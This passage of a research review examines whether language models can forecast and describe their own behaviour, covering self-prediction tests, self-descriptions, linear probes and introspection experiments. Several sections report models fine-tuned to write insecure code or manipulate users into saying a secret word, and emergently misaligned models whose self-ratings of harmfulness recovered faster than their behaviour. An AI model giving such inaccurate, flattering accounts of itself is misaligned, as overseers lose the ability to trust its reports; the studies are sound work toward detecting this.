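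The models learned this one kind of rate well, but the training transferred poorly. It improved self-reports about demographic bias in all four models, even after a correction for behaviour becoming more typical, but it didn't consistently improve self-reports about accuracy or sycophancy. Training on properties of single responses didn't transfer to rates either. It raised Llama's accuracy on single responses by 28 points, but the correlation between the model's plain self-reports and measured rates only went from +0.18 to +0.19.

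Blandfort and Pawar offer a conjecture to explain this. When a model is about to answer a prompt, the forward pass that produces the answer already represents it, so fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the forecast. A rate across many situations results from the weights as a whole, and no single forward pass represents it. Fine-tuning can then only store a fact, such as "for this kind of question, say 83", which won't help with other kinds.

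The conjecture fits the failure of plain self-reports better than it fits the item-based results. In the item-based method, a model forecasts its behaviour on up to 20 items separately, and the researchers average the forecasts. The model doesn't have to represent its overall rate, because simulating itself on each item should be enough. Yet the model did no better when the question was about itself. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that random variation between runs limits these forecasts. They propose several tests, including one in which the model writes out its answer to each item before making the forecast. If the forecasts improve, models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted.

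### Can another model act on the description?

A model might be able to describe its tendencies accurately but be bad at estimating them as percentages. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), named after programs that print their own source code, had ten models describe themselves in prose instead. It then used each description as another model's system prompt and checked whether that model's choices became more like those of the model described.

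The test consists of 110 choices between two options, such as a rounded figure for a headline or the exact one. To compare two models, the researchers calculate

fidelity = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence,

where the divergence measures how far apart the models' probabilities are on each question. Fidelity is 1 if the probabilities are identical, and 0 if the models always choose opposite options. If one model always picks the first option and another picks it half the time, their fidelity on that question is 0.69. A model compared with a second run of itself scored 0.979 on average, and two different models scored about 0.89 before either had read a description.

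| Text given to the other model | Average change in fidelity to the target |
|---|---|
| The author's 500-word self-description | −0.018 |
| Unrelated prose of similar length | −0.010 |
| The author's answers to the 110 test questions | +0.097 |
| A policy that assigns a persona | +0.198 |
| A self-description written under that policy | +0.185 |

Self-descriptions didn't help on average, whether they were 100 or 2,000 words long and whether or not the model that wrote them knew what they were for. For every kind of self-description used as a system prompt, the researchers could rule out an average gain of 0.01 or more for these models and texts. A prompt can change another model's choices enough to produce a larger gain, because the answer key produced a gain of 0.097 in the first group of three models. In two further groups, whose members were more alike to begin with, the answer key's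 gain was 0.046 and 0.062.

The assigned personas show that models can also follow a general description. One persona favours caution and human oversight, another autonomy and risk, and the third the greatest total welfare. When a model assigned one of these personas described itself, other models that read the description made choices much closer to the persona's. But the first model could describe itself by restating the persona in its prompt, which a model without a persona could not do. The personas' choices also differed more from the other models' usual choices, which left more room for a gain.

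When two models had the same information, it made no detectable difference which one wrote the description. Babu and colleagues gave two models the same list of the first model's choices on other questions, and each wrote a description from it. The first model scored 0.852 when using its own description and 0.846 when using the other model's. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison of records, which involved numerical forecasts, had the same outcome.

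The self-descriptions shifted other models' choices more than unrelated prose did, but mostly not towards those of the model that wrote them. Descriptions by different models tended to shift a given reader model's choices in similar directions, as one would expect if much of their content were generic. Reading its own description even made a model less like itself, with fidelity falling from 0.979 to 0.918.

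This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than the failed forecasts. A description can be accurate without indicating whether the model that wrote it prefers rounded figures. The models wrote their descriptions without seeing the questions, and the researchers had picked questions on which models give stable but different answers. A better test of what models know about themselves would be to have the model that wrote the description predict its own choice on each question, and have another model predict the same choices.

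### When self-reports do match behaviour

Psychological questionnaires written for people might suit models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tests this with 300 items on habits typical of chatbots, such as agreeing too readily, refusing too much and hedging. The models' self-reports still didn't match their behaviour, except on verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also reports an inconsistent relationship between self-reports and behaviour. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour.

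In the NeurIPS paper *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement between models' reports and their behaviour under certain conditions. They asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, then gave them the task. They repeated this under 54 combinations of settings, such as temperature and system prompt, and checked whether a model's reports and behaviour varied together.

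| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was +0.40, about as high as the correlation between people's stated intentions and their behaviour. The Big Five, a standard personality questionnaire, predicted nothing even then.

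The drop for sycophancy shows how misleading it can be to collect self-reports and behaviour in the same conversation. The reports were fairly stable between the two set-ups (a correlation of +0.59), but the behaviour wasn't (−0.02), because seeing its earlier answers changed how the model behaved. A self-report that influences the behaviour isn't much of a forecast, just as a person who announces a diet may eat less that day because of the announcement.

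The correlation held up better for honesty, so self-reports can carry information from one conversation to another. But when Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. Assigning personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them. The study also has no generic-subject control or outside predictor. If a new system prompt makes a model more careful, another model that reads the prompt might predict this as well as the model itself does.

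The implicit bias result is odd because models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. An observer who knew about this pattern could predict a model's behaviour by reversing its report, even though the report would be inaccurate.

### Describing habits learned in fine-tuning

The best evidence that models know their own general tendencies comes from models that researchers have trained to have an unusual habit. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without ever describing it, then asked the models about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and can state that its code is insecure. General knowledge of AI assistants wouldn't suggest that answer, since assistants normally try to write secure code.

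Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with open models. One model learned to prefer a large but uncertain reward to a smaller guaranteed one. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third played a game in which it had to get a user to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. Bozoukov and colleagues then asked each model about its behaviour: whether it preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was, or which word it wanted the user to say. The models correctly described their trained behaviour in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about code, and 66% and 56% of answers for two secret words.

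These results don't contradict the weak forecasts in *Strangers to Themselves*, because the tasks are different. A model can correctly report that it takes risks in general without being able to predict which situations make it take more. Correlation across conditions measures only the second ability. Blandfort and Pawar also looked at overall levels, and the reports were generic there too. Other models' self-reports erred by almost exactly as much as the target's own did, for example by 8 and 9 points on sycophancy. But a model fine-tuned only on risky choices may differ from an ordinary model much more than the models in their study, which had no such training, differ from one another.

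A simple mechanism could produce reports like those of Betley's models. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning of this kind often amounts to adding a constant vector to the network's activations, which steers everything the model writes towards a general concept. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector was enough to reproduce the self-descriptions in all three of their experiments. A vector that makes the model choose the gamble by pushing it towards "risk" may also make it answer "risk" when asked for its preference. The report would be true and would have the same cause as the behaviour, but the model would not have examined its choices to produce it.

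That might still count as a crude self-model, since one compact representation drives both the behaviour and an accurate report of it. The generic-subject control would help test this. If the fine-tuned model also said that people or other AI systems prefer risk, the vector would be about risk rather than the model. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about "you", so they can't show whether it would. The vectors for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, which is evidence against a general ability to self-describe.

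The stored-fact and shared-cause explanations imply different results when the behaviour changes again. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model broadly harmful (emergent misalignment). They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

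The models' ratings of their own harmfulness tracked their measured harmfulness across 15 versions, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But the self-ratings recovered faster than the behaviour. For the trivia models, measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Part of the difference may arise because measured harmfulness was based on the worst of ten responses, which gives a high score even to a model that is only occasionally harmful. Even so, someone relying on the self-ratings would have thought the models were almost fully repaired.

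In other models, reports and behaviour do not match. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system.

| Fine-tuned on | Questions with at least one harmful response in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
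|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The last three versions did rate themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original Qwen did when the researchers asked in other ways, so the result depends partly on the question. When asked to predict how harmful their response to a particular prompt would be, all six guessed too high for harmless responses and too low for harmful ones. Seeing the response first helped only a little.

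Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate reports need not involve access to internal states. A model that has learned to play a malicious assistant can say what such an assistant would say about itself. In a preliminary analysis of the activations, they found one direction that tracked harmful behaviour and another that tracked self-assessment, and the two were nearly at right angles in every version. Fine-tuning may therefore separately change what a model does and what it says about itself, even in the versions where its behaviour and self-description agree.

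## What the network's internal states reveal about its coming output

In the fine-tuned Qwen models that Weckauff and colleagues examined, harmful behaviour and harmful self-descriptions seemed to have separate causes inside the network. A single answer and the model's forecast of it could also have separate causes. The network might contain information about a response before writing any of it, yet produce a forecast that doesn't use that information. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to examine the network's activations as well as its outputs.

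### From "Mount" to "Fuji" to "u"

Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation with the prompt "Near the summits of Mount". Suppose a model would continue it with "Fuji". In the hypothetical version, the model reads the same words and has to output the second character of its continuation. If it simulates itself, a single forward pass goes roughly like this:

1. The earlier layers process the quoted prompt and form a representation of "Fuji", much as they would if the model were about to write the word.
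2. The later layers retrieve the spelling of "Fuji" and extract the "u".
3. The last layers make "u" the most probable next token.

The order matters because, in a forward pass, a layer can use what lower layers have computed, at the current token and at earlier ones, but not what higher layers compute. If an 80-layer network computes "Fuji" by layer 50, it has 30 layers left to work out the spelling. If it doesn't compute "Fuji" until layer 78, only two layers remain and the forecast will probably fail, even though the model could easily have given the ordinary answer. The network can start working on the continuation at "Mount", well before the end of the question, but later tokens can still only use the result in a higher layer than the one that produced it.

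If a model forecasts its output by self-simulation, its forecasts should therefore be worse for prompts whose answers form in the network's late layers. During the hypothetical question, "Fuji" should be detectable in the middle layers before "u" is. If a researcher overwrites "Fuji" with "Everest" there, the forecast should change from "u" to "v". None of this would happen in a model that had only learned that "u" is often the second letter of its answers.

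This explanation also predicts that the network will have trouble with longer answers. To forecast the second word of its continuation, the network has to form "Fuji", work out what would follow it and extract the property, all in one pass through its layers. This fits Binder and colleagues' experiments, in which accuracy fell steeply after the first word.

But a word further ahead isn't always harder to predict. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers traced a model's computation and found that it chose a rhyme word before writing the line that contained it. A forecast might therefore get the rhyme right but the words leading up to it wrong.

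Few studies have tested self-simulation directly. Binder and colleagues inferred the mechanism from behaviour, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that most earlier work on introspection did not investigate activations. The attention analysis in Introspect-Bench examined a network's internals, but it doesn't show whether the network forms its answer before the forecast. The patching experiment in *Introspective Coupling* comes closest to the "Everest" test, but it concerned hints in multiple-choice questions and wasn't conclusive. The full sequence, in which "Fuji" forms first and the forecast of "u" depends on it, is still a conjecture.

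### Reading the length of an unwritten response

There is better evidence on whether networks contain information about longer responses, and most of it comes from linear probes. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. With only two activations, 2 and 5, weights of 30 and 10 and a constant of 40, the estimate would be 60 + 50 + 40 = 150 tokens. Researchers record activations for many prompts, choose the weights that best fit the known results, and test the probe on new prompts. The network itself stays the same. Because a probe can do nothing more than a weighted sum, an accurate estimate suggests that the information was already in the activations in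 a simple form.

Merzouk and colleagues trained one kind of probe to estimate the length of a response from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared the probe with a baseline that always guesses the median length for the dataset. These are the average errors, in tokens, for Llama 3.1 8B:

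| Prompts | Always guessing the median | Probe | Probe error as a share of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| Count up to a given number | 150.2 | 29.7 | 0.20 |
| School maths problems | 58.7 | 42.3 | 0.72 |
| Competition maths problems | 166.3 | 115.3 | 0.69 |
| Academic multiple-choice questions | 204.2 | 117.2 | 0.57 |
| Problems that call for long reasoning | 212.2 | 141.7 | 0.67 |
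| Trivia | 57.9 | 44.2 | 0.76 |

The strong counting results mean little because the prompt contains the number that determines the length. On the other datasets, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's across the three models, so the activations contain information about length, but the estimates are rough. They also cover only fairly short responses, because the researchers cut generation off at 1,024 tokens and excluded unfinished responses. This removed about a third of Llama's responses to the long-reasoning problems.

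Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because random sampling produces responses of different lengths to the same prompt. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each school maths problem ten times. Using the median length of nine responses to predict the length of the tenth gave an average error of 34.8 tokens, not far below the probe's error of 42.3.

A regression that used only the prompt's length and words achieved about half of the probe's improvement on school maths, reducing the error from 58.7 to 50.5. The other half could reflect something the model has computed about its own answer, or it could reflect how many steps the problem needs, which another model could estimate just as well. The study has no comparison with another model's activations, so it doesn't show that any of this information is private to the model.

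A second kind of probe estimated the number of tokens remaining at every point in the response. If the activations at the end of the prompt contained all the available information about length, counting down from the first estimate would be as accurate as making a new estimate at each token. For Llama's answers to school maths problems, counting down gave an average error of 44.0 tokens, and new estimates gave 36.6. New estimates were better by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. So in most cases the activations gain information about length as the model writes, as one would expect if the length depends partly on steps the network hadn't computed by the end of the prompt.

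The probe's estimate can also rise. In Qwen3-4B's maths answers, it rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction. At comparable points elsewhere, it fell by about one token. The network's internal states may reflect that more work remains. But the probe may just have learned that "Wait" tends to come before long passages, and Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't rule this out.

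They then tested whether the direction the probe had found affects behaviour. While Llama solved school maths problems, they added the probe's layer 24 weight vector to that layer's activations. Depending on the sign and strength of the addition, the average response ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 normally. At the two other layers they tried, most additions damaged the text or failed to change its length as intended. They chose layer 24 after seeing the results, and they didn't check whether a random direction would have had a similar effect.

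Even if steering worked perfectly, it would not show whether the network normally uses this information, because steering could change the output in a different way from the network's usual process. Merzouk and colleagues make this point and therefore avoid calling the estimate a plan.

### Length that a probe can read and a model can't state

When Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the length of their responses in words, most did no better than always guessing the most common length. Yet Merzouk and colleagues found that a weighted sum of a small model's activations could predict response length better than a constant guess on every dataset they tried. Similarly, a probe on Llama's activations was informative about whether its answers were correct, while its stated confidence was not.

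Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, seem to measure the gap directly. Their aim is practical. Servers process several requests at once, and computing time goes to waste when short responses have to wait for long ones. They compared methods for predicting the length of responses by several models, including Qwen2.5 7B:

| Method | Average error in tokens |
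|---|---|
| Activations, with more weight on tokens after which the model is less sure what comes next | 103 |
| Activations at the last token only | 127 |
| Activations, plain average over the prompt | 155 |
| A separate small language model trained on prompts | 150 |
| Asking a language model to state the length | 302 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Xie and colleagues describe that method as prompting or fine-tuning Vicuna, a different language model, so the stated lengths may not be Qwen's predictions about its own output. One of the method's error figures, 197.87, appears for three different target models, which suggests a mistake in the table.

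In the rest of the table, Qwen's activations gave better estimates than the separate small model when the researchers combined them in the right way, but not when they took a plain average. Xie and colleagues also predicted the lengths of GPT-4's and Claude 2's responses from activations, and again beat the other methods. Outsiders can't read either model's activations, so these must have come from some other network. Evidently, much of what activations reveal about length is information about the prompt that many networks extract.

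A model can decide when to stop without knowing in advance how long its response will be. It only has to recognise, at each token, whether the response is complete, just as a person following a recipe can tell when the dish is finished without having known at the start how long it would take. Xie and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that if a model can decide when to stop, its internal states must already contain signals about the eventual length, but this doesn't follow. The probe results are needed to show whether the states contain such signals.

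One reason a model might fail to state a response length that a probe can read is lack of practice. The probe for school maths learned from about 7,500 problems with known response lengths. A model that hasn't been trained to predict its response lengths has had no such feedback, and it has to convert whatever it represents into a number of words. If this is the main obstacle, fine-tuning should remove much of it.

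Alternatively, the information may be absent when the model predicts its output. Merzouk and colleagues read the activations at the end of an ordinary prompt, when the model was about to answer. At the end of a hypothetical question, the model is about to output a number, and the network may never enter the state that precedes a long answer. Researchers could check by running the same probe on activations from the hypothetical question. A good estimate would mean the model has the information but fails to report it, while a poor one would mean the model probably isn't simulating its answer.

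### What a classifier can do with the input alone

A successful probe shows what a researcher can learn from a network's activations. It is evidence of self-knowledge only if the network also uses that information when it reports on itself, and if the information is more than a restatement of the prompt.

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, turns these worries into two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that the report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a representation of the model's own internal representations. The paper tests for privileged access in two earlier experiments where models seemed to report on their own activations.

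Ji-An and colleagues (2025) chose a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activation space and measured how far the model's activations lay along it for short sentences describing actions. They used these measurements to divide the sentences into two groups, each with its own label. After seeing labeled examples, Llama labeled new sentences well above chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

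But the sentences also differ in obvious ways. For example, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" describes something wrong only if "loved" is changed to "hated". If the direction separates good actions from bad ones, Llama can work out the pattern from the sentences without monitoring its activations.

In the first of two controls, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the direction. The new direction had no obvious meaning, but it still determined each sentence's label, so a model that could read its own activations could in principle have predicted the labels perfectly. But Llama's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

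The second control was for the directions along which the activations varied most, which Ji-An and colleagues had found without using moral labels. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier only on the network's input, the vectors it looks up for each token before its first layer. With the same number of examples, this classifier matched or beat Llama.

The other experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), gave models false information that conflicted with what they had learned in training, such as a text implying that the capital of France is Rome. From the activations, the researchers calculated how strongly the network represented each answer and sorted the results into three levels. The models had to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign of any conflict:

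| Predictor | Strength of the true answer | Strength of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier for Llama | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier for Gemma | 57% | 50% |

The classifiers had an advantage because they could learn from a training half of 450 examples, while the models were given 30. Still, the classifiers' input was little more than two names, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the task requires a model to inspect its beliefs. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up simple properties such as how common a name is.

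These controls show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but not that they lacked it. The result with shuffled labels comes closer to showing that they lacked it, but a model with some access to its activations might still fail, because finding one arbitrary direction among thousands from a list of examples is a hard learning problem.

Self-prediction of second letters holds up better against this sort of control. When Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama, they in effect trained a very powerful classifier on the input alone. It predicted Llama's outputs clearly less well than Llama did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that self-simulation satisfies the first condition, since an outside observer can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But an observer with a nearly identical model could come close.

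The paper's second experiment tests whether models can detect a current internal state, which is a different ability from predicting an output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected concepts into Claude's activations, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named them about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections, and they still couldn't tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. They may therefore be detecting that something is odd without detecting what it is. Outsiders can't access Claude's activations, so this test doesn't show what Claude does. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller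 (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection.

### "Fuji" and "I am about to say Fuji"

If researchers confirmed every step of the Fuji example, they would show that the network contains a representation of "Fuji", which is about a mountain. Second-order computation would require a representation like "my answer will be Fuji", which is about the network's own answer. Forecasting "u" requires only the first representation, so *Can LLMs Introspect?* concludes that self-simulation doesn't meet the second condition.

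The paper explains the difference with an analogy from programming. Every program uses values in memory, but some programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Accurate reports don't show which kind a program is. For example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold could be highly reliable without monitoring its own states.

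Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They suggest checking whether the network uses the supposed self-representation for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. They also suggest checking whether the representation still responds to the thing it is supposed to represent when researchers remove the cue that usually accompanies that thing.

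A model's predictions about other models can help show whether it represents an answer as its own. If a network represents "Fuji" as its own answer, it should be able to distinguish that from "Everest" as the answer another model would give. The evidence so far suggests that models don't do this well. Binder and colleagues, and Blandfort and Pawar, found that when models are asked to predict another model, their predictions tend to match their own behaviour better than the other model's. This is what one would expect if the network forms an answer without marking whose answer it is.

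Lindsey, who classes self-prediction as self-modelling and not as introspection, draws a related line. A report demonstrates introspective awareness, on this view, if it meets four criteria:

- It accurately describes an internal state.
- It would change if that state were different.
- The model doesn't infer it from its own earlier outputs.
- It comes from an internal representation of the state, and isn't just the state expressing itself in words.

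The fourth criterion excludes a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because a researcher has stimulated neurons that make it say "love". Lindsey doesn't claim to have directly demonstrated the representations it requires. The experiments rely on questions that the model can't answer merely by saying the concept's name, such as whether it notices an unusual thought.

Self-simulation shows why that kind of indirect evidence needs care. The model can't answer "What is the second character?" just by saying "Fuji" either, because it has to pick out the second letter. But it can do that without recognizing that "Fuji" is what it was going to say. A yes-or-no question about unusual thoughts is harder to answer this way, though the smoke-alarm objection applies to it too.

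There is also evidence of self-modelling without self-simulation. Lindsey describes an earlier case study of how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The mechanism that makes this judgement appears to work separately from those that retrieve the facts. A model could therefore predict that it will answer a question about a famous athlete without first retrieving the answer. A self-model would need this sort of shortcut, although this one covers only whether the model knows about a person or thing.

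One of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether models consult a record of a coming output. Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the experimenter forced it to output an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, Claude usually called it an accident. When the experimenter added a representation of "bread" to the activations from before the forced word, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often. Adding it afterwards had no such effect. Claude seems to have judged the word at least partly by comparing it with what its earlier activations made likely, instead of working out from scratch what it would have said. Claude was judging a word it had already output, but a forecast could in principle draw on the same activations.

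### Where a model keeps what it reports

The most detailed work on whether a model's reports and behaviour share an internal cause concerns learned preferences rather than single answers. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 invented characters with random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. They never trained it to report those preferences.

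For much of its training, the model could act on preferences that it couldn't describe accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the trained weights layer by layer. In the version that reported accurately, the preferences appeared to be located five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers then tried to produce this change deliberately in Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that couldn't report its preferences accurately after ordinary training. Its reports improved markedly when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

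This fits the argument about depth in the Fuji example, that a network can only put something into words if enough layers remain after it has computed it. It also suggests that a model might behave consistently but forecast poorly because the information arises too late in the network for the forecast to use. It doesn't show whether that happens with answers to single prompts, because training stored these preferences in the weights, while a single answer depends on the prompt.

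Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise trustworthy reports without checking their content. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then scored the similarity of the two patterns, where 1 means identical in shape. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

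A further test supported this. The researchers switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share. In the inaccurate reporters, the most important weights for choosing were concentrated around layer 49 of 64, and those for reporting around layer 38. In the accurate reporters, both peaked at layer 38.

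This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a cause with the behaviour they describe. But the 32 pairs are not fully independent, because the researchers built every accurate reporter on the 3,000-step version of Qwen and every inaccurate one on the 1,000-step version. The difference might be specific to those two versions. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so you can't tell from an individual model's score whether its report is trustworthy.

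The same method could test whether a model predicts its output by simulating itself. If it does, the parts of the network that produce "Fuji" should also matter when the model forecasts the second letter, "u", and the two computations should diverge in the later layers that handle spelling. Some overlap would appear even without self-simulation, because both tasks involve reading the same words about a mountain. Researchers would therefore need to compare this overlap with the overlap found when the model forecasts the second letter of another model's answer.
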